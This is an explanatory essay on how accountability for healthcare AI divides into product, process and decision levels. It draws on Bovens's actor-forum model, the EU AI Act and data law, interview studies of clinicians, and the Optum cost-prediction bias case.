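# Accountability for healthcare AI at the product, process and decision levels, and the governance mechanisms that serve each

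## What does accountability mean when AI is used in patient care?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, sort emergency patients by urgency and check prescriptions. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn patterns from large collections of past patient data and apply them to new patients. A clinician usually still makes the decision, but what the clinician sees depends on the people who collected the data, built the model, approved it for sale and installed it. Accountability concerns which of these people and organisations must explain their actions when a patient does badly, to whom they must explain them, and what consequences they could face.

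### Actor, forum and principal

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

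Under this definition, a press release is not an account, because it is addressed to nobody in particular and nobody can question it. The consequences need only be possible, so a tribunal that hears a surgeon's explanation and clears her has still held her to account. A body that could never act on what it heard would only be receiving information. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress.

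Political scientists had older terms for much of this. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, starts from delegation, in which a principal, such as the citizens of a country, gives an agent, such as a government, the power to make decisions in some domain. The principal can ask the agent for information about its actions and the reasons for them, and may impose a sanction if the agent fails to supply them. Lindberg adds that the agent must have had some discretion and that there must be a standard for judging its conduct. Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, later dismissed Bovens's version as reinventing the wheel.

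That verdict is too harsh for healthcare. As Bovens noted, courts and professional associations call doctors to account without having delegated anything to them, and a scheme with only a principal and an agent has no obvious place for such bodies. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, combine the two vocabularies. A principal delegates a task to an agent, the agent answers for it to a forum, and the principal and the forum may be different parties, though the paper then treats them as one for simplicity. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, keep them apart. In their framework, from Delft University of Technology, the patient is the principal, because patients entrust their health to others and live with the result, while separate institutions do the questioning and judging. Patients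 fit this role imperfectly, because a principal typically sets the rules of the accountability mechanism, as Novelli and colleagues remark, and patients don't write the rules of medical boards.

### The roles in one case

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read chest X-rays. The software marks possible nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, and a radiologist looks at the image and the marks and writes the report. In one case, the software marks nothing, the radiologist agrees, and a year later the patient turns out to have had a tumour that was visible on that X-ray. Four actors contributed to the report.

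| Actor | Its part | A forum it answers to | What the forum can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, such as a hospital with an archive of old X-rays | Collected and shared the images | Data protection authority | Did it have a lawful basis for sharing them? |
| Developer | Built, tested and sold the software | Device regulator, or the independent body that checks the product before sale | Do the test results support the intended use? |
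| Deployer, here the hospital | Bought, installed and monitored the software | Health inspectorate | Did it check the software on its own patients and train its staff? |
| Clinician, here the radiologist | Read the image and signed the report | Professional board or disciplinary tribunal | Did the reading meet professional standards? |

A court may question any of the four. The patient has no row because she is the principal, the person on whose behalf all four work. She can bring a matter to a forum by complaining or suing, but she does not decide it. The software has no row either, because it cannot owe anyone an explanation or be penalized.

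Some forums are inside the hospital. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026) reports that many radiology departments have adopted peer-review programmes and discrepancy conferences, which exist more for learning than for punishment. Such meetings only just pass Bovens's test. Colleagues ask questions and form a judgment, and although the consequence may be no worse than embarrassment, Bovens allows informal consequences.

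Bagave and colleagues sort what the actors answer for into products, processes and decisions. They point out that in arrangements like this one, the patient experiences the organisations' work as a single system, yet each organisation answers to its own authority and no body oversees the whole.

### Responsibility, liability and transparency

People often use these words as synonyms for accountability, but the missed tumour shows how they differ. Responsibility can be entirely private. If the radiologist comes across the old image, sees her mistake and feels guilty about it, she is taking moral responsibility, but she is not accountable if nobody ever asks her about it. Novelli and colleagues write that being accountable only to oneself is not being accountable at all. A person can also be accountable without being morally responsible. For example, a hospital director may have to answer to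 an inspectorate for a botched installation that she knew nothing about.

Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of harm, usually by paying compensation. Bovens counts civil remedies among the consequences an actor may face, so a lawsuit can serve both liability and accountability. But a hospital can meet its liability without giving an account, as when its insurer settles a patient's claim and nobody explains what went wrong.

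Transparency means making information available. A developer that publishes its software's error rates is being transparent, but it is accountable for those figures only if some body can ask why the software misses more nodules in one group of patients than in another, and can act on the answer. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because it gives forums information to use.

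### Looking back and looking forward

An inquiry into the missed tumour would look backward. *Humanising processes after harm part 2* (2024), on what patients and families go through after safety incidents, uses Sharpe's distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking accountability. Backward-looking accountability means accepting that one must answer for an outcome that has already happened. The United Kingdom's duty of candour, which obliges healthcare organisations to tell patients when care has gone wrong, is a step towards this. Forward-looking accountability concerns the roles and obligations that people take on to reach a goal, including the repair of harm. Novelli and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI. "Proactive" accountability sets requirements before anything has happened, while "reactive" accountability starts from an event and proceeds to explanations and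 sanctions.

Bovens would object to some of this, because he regards accountability as retrospective and puts rules that steer conduct in advance under the broader concept of control. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because a review can look back at a developer's conduct before the product reaches any patient. When a developer submits X-ray software for approval, it justifies what it has already done, including how it chose the images and tested the model. The assessor can question the answers and refuse approval, so the process meets Bovens's full definition of accountability. A law that required developers to test their models but entitled nobody to ask whether they had would only be control.

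### Many hands and many eyes

Bovens calls it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. The X-ray software may have missed the tumour because the archive held few tumours of that type, because the developer set the threshold for marking a nodule too high, or because the hospital's scanner produced images unlike those in the archive. The radiologist may also have looked less carefully because the software had marked nothing, and all of these causes may have combined.

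According to Bovens, a forum can hold an organisation or its members to account in four ways. It can hold the organisation accountable as a whole, and not the individuals in it. It can hold the person at the top accountable for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for the group, which is quick but usually unfair. Or it can try to establish what each individual contributed and judge them accordingly. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, and medical disciplinary tribunals follow it.

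Healthcare AI strains all of these strategies. Bovens devised them for large public organisations, each with a boundary and a chain of command, but nobody is in charge of the data supplier, the developer and the hospital together. Judging individuals requires knowing who contributed what, which is hard to establish when many hands are involved. Novelli and colleagues add that an opaque model creates much the same problem, since even a forum that could question everyone involved might not find out why the model gave its output.

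Conversely, in the problem of many eyes, one actor faces several forums, each with its own criteria. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and the developer of the X-ray software could face most of them. A data protection authority will want the developer to hold as little patient information as possible, while an assessor checking whether the software works equally well for every ethnic group will want it to hold more.

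Novelli and colleagues write that managing these problems badly can lead to either an accountability gap, in which no one answers, or a surplus, in which procedures pile up inefficiently. Lindberg quotes John Stuart Mill's view that responsibility is void "when nobody knows who is responsible", but also records the contrary argument that overlapping layers of accountability protect better against the misuse of power. That argument has limited force in the X-ray case because each forum in the table looks at one actor, so the layers hardly overlap. Bagave and colleagues observe that information goes missing between stages, which leaves room for scapegoating.

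### Medicine before AI, and what AI changes

Bagave and colleagues describe accountability in conventional medicine as well established and mature, with healthcare providers holding the power to decide and several levels of authority overseeing them. *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* (2017), however, describes a profession that traditionally blamed errors on the failings of individual clinicians, the "bad apples", yet largely failed to deal with actual wrongdoing. According to *Out of this world* (2025), healthcare is still a long way behind other safety-critical industries in adopting a "just culture", which asks why an error happened and how to make it less likely, rather than starting with blame.

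Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has moved toward what it calls a No Blame Culture. In *No Blame No Gain?*, Parker and Davies (2020) object that its defenders typically fail to distinguish blaming people from holding them responsible. They argue that a professional can justifiably be held responsible for a foreseeable and avoidable error, even in difficult working conditions, and that colleagues can recognise this without condemning the person. So when AI arrived, medicine had not settled how much individuals should answer for errors and how much the systems around them should.

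AI weakens the case for holding only the individual clinician accountable. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) used the example of an AI system for treating sepsis to argue that clinicians and safety engineers have less control over such a system's decisions, and less understanding of how it makes them, than is assumed in standard practice. They concluded that assessments of accountability for patient harm should also include developers and safety engineers.

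### What clinicians expect

Interviews with staff suggest that hospitals have not yet adapted to this. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) invited 58 people at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands and recruited 40, a mix of clinicians, administrators and AI developers. They interviewed 25 individually and 15 in focus groups, then coded the transcripts by theme. Twenty-eight participants (70%) thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought developers or the institution should share accountability. At least 11 participants held both views.

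A junior doctor who worked with chest X-ray software praised it for finding subtle nodules, but worried that if it wrongly prompted invasive tests, "patients might blame me, not the system". A developer asked whether the user or the algorithm is at fault when a triage tool misjudges a patient's urgency, and wanted an agreed protocol for flagging such incidents. One administrator said that staff log every AI recommendation and whether anyone overrode it. These logs would help staff account for decisions, but clinicians were concerned that they do not feed into the trust's process for investigating serious incidents.

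These are the views of volunteers at a single trust, and no patients took part. The paper also gives two incompatible breakdowns of its sample, one with 20 clinicians and one with 28, so readers cannot tell from the percentages whether clinicians and developers disagree. Most participants thought the clinician should be accountable, but they were divided over whether the clinician should be accountable alone.

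The uncertainty was greater in Jordan. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, approached 31 clinicians and interviewed 22 of them at eight institutions, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists and allied health professionals. None of the 22 knew of any Jordanian legislation on clinical AI, though this doesn't prove that no rule applies. A psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a harmful recommendation, but questioned whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too, and said that Jordanian law didn't settle the matter. A cardiologist saw risk in both overriding and following the AI, because a doctor who overrides it must explain why if the outcome is bad, and a doctor who follows bad advice is still the professional in charge.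 An intensive-care nurse said that nurses "carry risk but not authority" when asked to imagine challenging an order that a doctor had based on AI advice.

Many of the Jordanian participants were imagining future use, and one general practitioner had never seen a clinical AI. Their answers are therefore predictions, though what clinicians expect can still affect how they act. Several participants wanted developers, institutions and clinicians each to have clearly defined duties, with legal protection for clinicians who rely in good faith on a validated tool. Many said that without such rules they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended.

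## What are the product, process and decision levels?

Several of the clinicians in Jordan wanted clearly defined duties for developers, institutions and themselves. Bagave and colleagues' framework, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, sorts such duties into three levels. At the product level, an actor is accountable for the quality of something it hands over, such as a dataset or a model. At the process level, it is accountable for how it developed, tested, installed or monitored a system. The decision level concerns choices about a particular patient.

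The missed tumour raises a question at each level: whether the software found enough nodules in its tests (product), whether the hospital tried it on its own patients before relying on it (process), and whether the radiologist should have reported this particular X-ray as clear (decision). The answers are partly independent. Software that finds 95 of every 100 nodules may be a good product, and the hospital may have installed it carefully, but the software will still miss the other five. A radiologist who overlooks one of those five may or may not have read the image competently.

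### The gap between "what" and "how"

Bagave and colleagues complain that regulators tell people what to achieve but mostly leave them to work out how. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need an independent check before sale, to use "sufficiently representative" data. It does not specify how many images of elderly women a developer of X-ray software would need.

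Different professions have approached accountability in different ways. In the technical literature, Bagave and colleagues found five main kinds of technology that engineers had proposed to support it: checks on the quality and origin of data, federated learning (in which several hospitals train one model without pooling their records), blockchains, explainability methods, and arrangements that keep a human in the loop. The engineers had varied aims, including privacy and resistance to attack, and it was not always clear how a given tool would help hold anyone to account.

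The complaint is fair, though the EU planned to supply much of the detail separately, in harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management systems.

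The delay was one reason for the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk rules. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, those rules now apply from 2 August 2028. The Act already sets out what developers of these devices will have to do, but a European standard covers only one part of those requirements.

### From data collection to the clinic

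Bagave and colleagues work from the bottom up, starting with the people who build and use the system. They divide the work into data collection, data processing, modelling and deployment. Hospitals collect some data in electronic records, and other data come from connected devices outside the hospital, so a lay person with a heart monitor at home can be an actor too. Data scientists and engineers usually handle the processing and modelling, and clinicians use the result.

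For this pipeline, the framework pairs "means of control" with tools for giving answers. The means of control are rules that an authority can invoke, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, or the AI Act. The tools are what an actor can produce when the authority asks questions, such as a record of where the data came from, a log of the development work or an explanation of the model's output. Bagave and colleagues intend this pairing to connect the "what" to the "how", and it partly does. A developer learns that a record of data origins helps to justify a dataset's quality, but not how detailed the record must be.

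They also find three weaknesses in current practice. First, no body oversees the whole system, and unclear procedures for handing work from one institution to the next make this worse. Hospitals have long had reporting systems, but the rules for data and AI are new and keep changing. Developers often have little control over the setting in which clinicians use their model, and sometimes know little about that setting. Second, the clinician usually carries the risk of the final decision, even though many other people influenced it. Third, people in different disciplines miscommunicate. Even if an engineer's test report reaches the radiologist, she may not be able to tell from it when to distrust the software, and the engineer may never hear about the errors she notices.

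Bagave and colleagues infer these weaknesses from their map of the pipeline and from earlier literature, without observing hospitals directly. The unconnected logs that worried clinicians in the study by Nouis and colleagues offer some support, because information that goes missing inside one organisation can easily go missing between three. Bagave and colleagues recommend that the actors communicate better and share accountability for decisions. They do not propose a new body to oversee the pipeline.

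### How the levels derive from Bovens

Bovens classifies accountability relationships along four dimensions: the type of forum, the type of actor, the nature of the obligation, and the aspect of the actor's conduct that the forum examines. Under conduct, Bovens lists financial, procedural and product accountability, and leaves the list open. Bagave and colleagues keep products and procedures, leave out finance and add decisions. The addition suits medicine because a tribunal may review the treatment of one patient rather than a product or a general procedure.

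At the product level of the framework, the data supplier's product is data, the developer's is a model and the clinician's is a treatment plan. Bagave and colleagues assign data to privacy and data-sharing law, including the GDPR in the EU and HIPAA for health records in the US. They assign models to the AI Act and treatment plans to the rules of health authorities. Until 2028, however, the main EU law for models in medical products is device law. In *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) noted that device law already covered most AI with a medical purpose. Data protection authorities, device regulators and health authorities act as separate forums for these products. Bagave and colleagues think that organisations have strong motives to take this level seriously, because a poor product loses them money and damages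 their reputation.

At the process level, developers and hospitals answer for how they work, and the main tools are records and audits. Useful records would cover a team's choices, its operating procedures, each version of the system and the trade-offs the team considered. If the developer of the X-ray software raised the threshold for marking a nodule to cut false alarms, the record should show who decided this and on what evidence. An auditor can then check the developer's conduct against the applicable criteria and report to its management or a regulator.

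At the decision level, Bagave and colleagues want clinicians and the AI team to answer jointly for decisions the AI influenced, and they recommend explainability methods to help the two groups exchange information. They do not name a forum that could question both groups. In the X-ray case, only a court could question both, and only after someone had taken legal action.

Bagave and colleagues call this level "Decision Level (Joint) Accountability", a label that combines two of Bovens's dimensions: the aspect of conduct in question (a decision) and who has to answer for it (several actors jointly). Bovens treats these dimensions separately, so any kind of conduct can be paired with any kind of actor. One clinician could answer alone for a decision, and two companies could answer jointly for a model they built together. One can therefore accept the decision level and reject joint accountability.

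### A test for sorting mechanisms

Bovens's questions provide a practical test: who must justify what, and to whom? If no one is owed a justification, the mechanism may be useful, but it is not a form of accountability. Federated learning, for example, keeps X-rays inside each hospital, but it does not make anyone answerable to anyone else.

Where there is a forum, the level of accountability depends on what someone is accountable for. The product level covers the quality of something that one party passes to another, the process level covers a way of working that affects many patients, and the decision level covers a choice about one patient.

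The table applies the test to the main duties in the AI Act and to three mechanisms from outside it. "Regulator" here includes notified bodies, the independent organisations that check riskier devices before sale.

| Mechanism | What someone must justify | By whom, to whom | Level | Also helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of data origins | Where the data came from and who processed them | Data supplier, to data protection authority | Product | Process |
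| Article 9, risk management | How the team found and reduced foreseeable risks | Developer, to regulator | Process | Product |
| Article 10, data governance | Whether the data suit the intended purpose | Developer, to regulator | Product | Process |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Whether the system meets the legal requirements | Developer, to regulator | Product | Process |
| Article 12, record-keeping | How the system's events leave a trace | Developer, to regulator | Process | Decision |
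| Article 13, information for deployers | Whether users get clear and complete instructions | Developer, to regulator | Product | Decision |
| Article 14, human oversight | Whether people can understand and override the system | Developer, to regulator | Product | Decision |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Whether the system performs well and resists attack | Developer, to regulator | Product | Decision |
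| Article 17, quality management | How the developer organises its work | Developer, to regulator | Process | Product |
| Article 26, deployer duties | How the hospital staffs and monitors the system | Deployer, to regulator | Process | Decision |
| Explanation of an output, in a case review | Why the clinician followed or rejected the advice | Clinician, to hospital committee | Decision | Product |
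| Disciplinary hearing | Whether one patient's care met professional standards | Clinician, to tribunal | Decision | – |

The table includes explanation tools only because clinicians use them to justify their decisions. For example, a heat map that highlights part of an X-ray serves as a justification only when a colleague asks the radiologist why she agreed with the software and she points to the map.

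### Where the scheme strains

Bagave and colleagues place the AI Act mainly at the product level and find only "traces" of process-level accountability in it. But the Act's articles on risk management, record-keeping, quality management and the deployer's duties all concern ways of working, so the Act is more mixed than this suggests.

Article 14 is harder to assign to one level. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the duty concerns the system's design, which must allow the people overseeing the system to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override it in any particular situation. The developer justifies a product so that a clinician can make a better decision. Similarly, *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble, presents transparency partly as a way to help deployers fulfil their own obligations. The test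 therefore applies to individual duties rather than whole laws, and it classifies each duty by what someone must justify, regardless of who benefits.

The treatment plan causes a different problem, because Bagave and colleagues count it as the clinician's product but discuss decisions about treatment plans at the decision level. At the product level each actor answers for its own work, so the clinician alone would answer for the plan, but at the decision level she would share accountability with the AI team. The plan can sometimes be judged separately from the decisions, as when a physicist checks whether the doses in a radiotherapy plan are calculated correctly without asking whether the patient should have radiotherapy at all. In most of medicine, though, the plan consists of the decisions, and a tribunal would look at both together.

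Joint accountability also leaves out the hospital. Bagave and colleagues assign it to healthcare professionals and the AI development team, yet they argue that using an AI takes training, thought and time, all of which affect the clinician's decision. Hospitals control much of this, since they decide how many X-rays a radiologist must read in a morning and whether she gets training on the software. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A hospital that neglected these duties could have influenced the radiologist's report as much as the developer did. It would answer for the neglect at the process level, but under joint accountability it would have no part in explaining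 what happened to the patient.

Bagave and colleagues concede that their framework has no empirical grounding and leave this to future work. For instance, they have not shown that two investigators given the same incident file would assign its causes to the same levels. Interviews like those at the NHS trust show what staff expect, but testing the levels would require real incidents.

### Two rival layerings

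*Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) divides the subject differently. It proposes three kinds of audit for the models behind chatbots, which many companies adapt for their own products. Governance audits examine the procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities at the company that develops the model. Model audits test the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, checking qualities such as performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract its training data. Application audits examine the products that other companies build on the model, including their effects over time.

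Governance audits roughly match the process level, and model and application audits mostly match the product level. Separating the model from the application helps when, say, a hospital buys a note-writing tool from one company and the tool runs on another company's language model. The Delft framework has a single place for the AI model and a single AI team, so it would treat the two companies as one.

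Mökander and colleagues also specify how information should be shared. A model audit produces a report on the model's limitations, and the application audit checks whether the product's developer took those limitations into account. Logs from the application go back to the model's developer, and the governance audit checks that this developer has a way to use them. This is more concrete than anything Bagave and colleagues offer to address the unclear handovers they identify.

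Mökander and colleagues admit that these audits still overlap. For example, a review of training data could belong to either a governance audit or a model audit. They also leave open who should do the auditing, with options ranging from a government agency to private firms that the developer pays. They acknowledge that an audit is only as good as the institution behind it. For medical devices, they suggest adding application audits to the existing pre-sale checks.

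Kiseleva and colleagues divide transparency into three layers, according to who needs to understand the system. In the "insider" layer, developers must understand their own system. In the "internal" layer, developers must make it understandable to healthcare professionals, and in the "external" layer, those professionals must inform patients. Each layer depends on the one before it, since a radiologist cannot explain to a patient what the developer has not explained to her. Kiseleva and colleagues connect the insider and internal layers to medical device law and the external layer to informed consent, under which patients must learn the purpose, nature, consequences and risks of an intervention before agreeing to it.

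In the Delft framework of Bagave and colleagues, the patient can demand justice afterwards, but none of the levels includes a duty to tell her anything. In Kiseleva and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, her need to understand determines what the professional must know, which determines what the developer must supply. The scheme's insider layer fails the sorting test, because a developer that is transparent only to itself has no forum to answer to.

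Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the X-ray software often misses nodules behind the heart, and the radiologist never learned this. In Kiseleva and colleagues' scheme, this is a failure in the internal layer. Under Mökander and colleagues' scheme, the remedy would be for an auditor to check that such findings reach the people who build and use the product. The Delft levels are less helpful here, because the testing may have been thorough and the software adequate for most X-rays, while the failure lay in the handover. But if the patient asks who must answer for the report that described her X-ray as clear, her question belongs at the decision level. Neither of the other schemes covers it, because application audits examine effects on groups of users, and informed consent concerns what a patient learns before treatment.

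## Who answers for the data?

The dataset is the first product in the pipeline. A hospital that gives a developer its archive of chest X-rays may have no right to share the images, or may fail to protect them. Separately, the images may be unsuitable for training software to find tumours, even if the hospital shared them lawfully and securely.

The American company UnitedHealth has had both kinds of problem. In 2024, hackers broke into Change Healthcare, a subsidiary that processes medical claims. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Responses for Questions for the Record to Andrew Witty*, UnitedHealth's then chief executive testified that the breach could involve the data of a substantial proportion of people in the country. In 2019, researchers had reported that an algorithm from another subsidiary, Optum, underestimated how ill Black patients were. No data was stolen or leaked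 in that case. Bagave and colleagues place data under privacy and data-sharing law, which covers the hack but barely applies to the algorithm.

### Lawful handling and fitness for purpose

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data needs a lawful basis, must keep to its stated purposes and must secure the data. Stricter conditions apply to "special categories" such as health and ethnicity. The hospital answers to a data protection authority for sharing the X-rays, and so does the developer if it can still link them to patients. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these rules continue to apply alongside the AI Act. In the US, hospitals, insurers and their contractors have comparable duties under HIPAA.

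The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will require hospitals and other data holders to make many kinds of health data available from March 2029 for approved purposes, including research and the training of medical algorithms. National health data access bodies will issue permits, and permit holders will work on the data inside a secure computing environment.

Data can meet all these requirements and still not suit the task. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but an archive of accurate patient records may include hardly any elderly women. Article 10 of the AI Act covers whether data suit the task. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data for training and testing must be relevant to the intended purpose, represent the patients well enough and, "to the best extent possible", have no errors or gaps. The original proposal required data with no errors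 or gaps at all, although no large medical archive is free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, so X-rays from a specialist cancer centre may not suit software for general practice.

The developer must examine the data's origin, original purpose, labelling, gaps and likely biases, even when a hospital collected the data. It must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

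| Rule | Main concern | Who answers | To whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Lawful and secure handling | Hospital, and any developer holding identifiable data | Data protection authority | Order to stop; fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| HIPAA | Privacy and security of US health records | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Civil fines; prosecution for deliberate misuse |
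| Health Data Space | Access for approved reuse | Data holders and permit holders | Health data access body | Fines; loss of the permit |
| AI Act, Article 10 (from August 2028 for devices) | Fitness for the intended purpose | Developer | Notified body and national regulator | Refusal of a certificate; withdrawal from sale; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The Health Data Space will require datasets collected with public funding to carry a label describing their quality and usefulness. Apart from this limited step, none of these rules makes the supplying hospital answer for whether its archive suits the developer's purpose.

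### Describing a dataset

A provenance record traces data from their origin to the model. It starts with the hospital, scanner, dates and legal basis for sharing for each batch of X-rays. Whenever someone removes names, discards blurred images or adds labels, they record what they did and why. The team then gives the finished version of the dataset a permanent identifier and notes which models it trained on that version. If the software later misses tumours on images from one brand of scanner, the developer can trace the model back to its training data and may find that they included few such images.

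A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset, much as electronic components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. It answers standard questions about why the dataset was created, whom it includes, how people collected and labelled it, and which uses to avoid.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed version for medicine, the STANDING Together recommendations. Eighteen are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Creators should describe which groups are present or missing, how often a patient's ethnicity or other attributes are "unknown", whether gaps in the data differ between groups, and who chose the labels.

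Before testing, dataset users identify groups for whom the software might work badly, for example by consulting clinicians and people with relevant experience. They then justify using the dataset for the intended patients, measure performance in each group and report the uncertainty. They also look for problems in groups they had not identified beforehand, and report how the data's limits affect the product.

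More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations, but the online votes could remove an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. No items were removed that way, though a later meeting of 26 people removed three. The project did not test whether datasets documented this way lead to fairer software, and agreement among experts doesn't show that they do. The recommendations are voluntary, and Alderman and colleagues leave funders and regulators to decide whether to mandate them. A developer could still use the resulting documents as evidence under Article 10, which would give the documents a forum.

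### Federated learning and blockchain

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the same model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own X-rays and sends back only the model's adjusted numbers, so the images never leave the hospital. The coordinator averages the numbers and sends out the result for another round. Bagave and colleagues cite work that credits the technique with privacy, resistance to attack and "algorithmic accountability". The privacy claim is reasonable, although the returned numbers can sometimes reveal information about patients. Including more hospitals may also bring in a wider range of patients. But the developer cannot look at the images, which makes it harder to notice when a hospital has labelled its images badly.

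A blockchain is a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. Several organisations hold copies, so nobody can quietly alter an old entry. This could be useful for provenance records. However, if a radiologist recorded a tumour as a scar, the blockchain would preserve the mistake, so the literature that Bagave and colleagues summarise goes too far in listing "data accuracy" among the benefits.

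### An algorithm that predicted cost

The Optum case shows how accurate data can be wrong for a task. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They obtained the software's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

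The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score, because they cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. At the cut-off for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower costs to barriers to care, distrust and discrimination.

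To estimate the effect, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure overstates what better software could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the software was meant to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. The top group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, and its top group accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

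Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

Data protection law would probably not have caught any of this. The cost records could be accurate and secure, and leaving out race even looked like a precaution. HIPAA lets health organisations use records to coordinate care without asking each patient. In Europe, the GDPR could have required an assessment of the risks to patients' rights, which might in theory have uncovered the bias. But most organisations concentrate on data security in these assessments, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by digital-rights groups.

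Article 10 offers a better chance. The developer would have to write down its assumption that cost measures the need for care, and an assessor could challenge it. The Act's preamble, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, extends the quality requirements to labels, here the costs the model learned to predict. But Article 10 would apply only if the software counted as high-risk. A developer that tested for bias in cost predictions would also have found almost none, and adding more Black patients to the data would not have solved the problem. The STANDING Together recommendations cite cost as a risky substitute for need, but Alderman and colleagues wrote them with this case in mind.

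### What happened afterwards

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth almost immediately. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, they told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, citing a state ban on insurers using discriminatory algorithms. They were therefore enforcing discrimination law rather than data protection law. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product.

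Federal law has since moved in the same direction. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act applies a ban on discrimination to tools that support decisions about patient care. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that these include paper flowcharts for triage. Hospitals and insurers that receive federal money must try to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools. They answer to the same HHS office that enforces HIPAA, and could ultimately lose their funding if they don't comply. A court has struck down parts of the rule on gender identity (HHS, 2026), but its order did not concern race.

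The US may also drop its requirement that developers who supply predictive tools with certified health-record software disclose details of those tools, including information about the training data. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) described a proposal to cut back these disclosures, often called "model cards". According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, one reason HHS gave was that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful.

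### Using sensitive data to find bias

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because the hospital's records included race. A developer that avoids collecting ethnicity, as privacy law encourages, cannot run the same check. The original AI Act therefore allowed developers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to developers of other systems and models. The European Union reasons in the preamble that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. The permission already applies, so developers can start checking for bias before the high-risk duties take effect.

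Under *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, organisations may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit reuse and apply strong security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. They must also control and document access, keep other parties from seeing the data, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Their records must explain why they needed the data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, while Article 4a permits everyone else to use sensitive data for this purpose but does not require them to look for bias.

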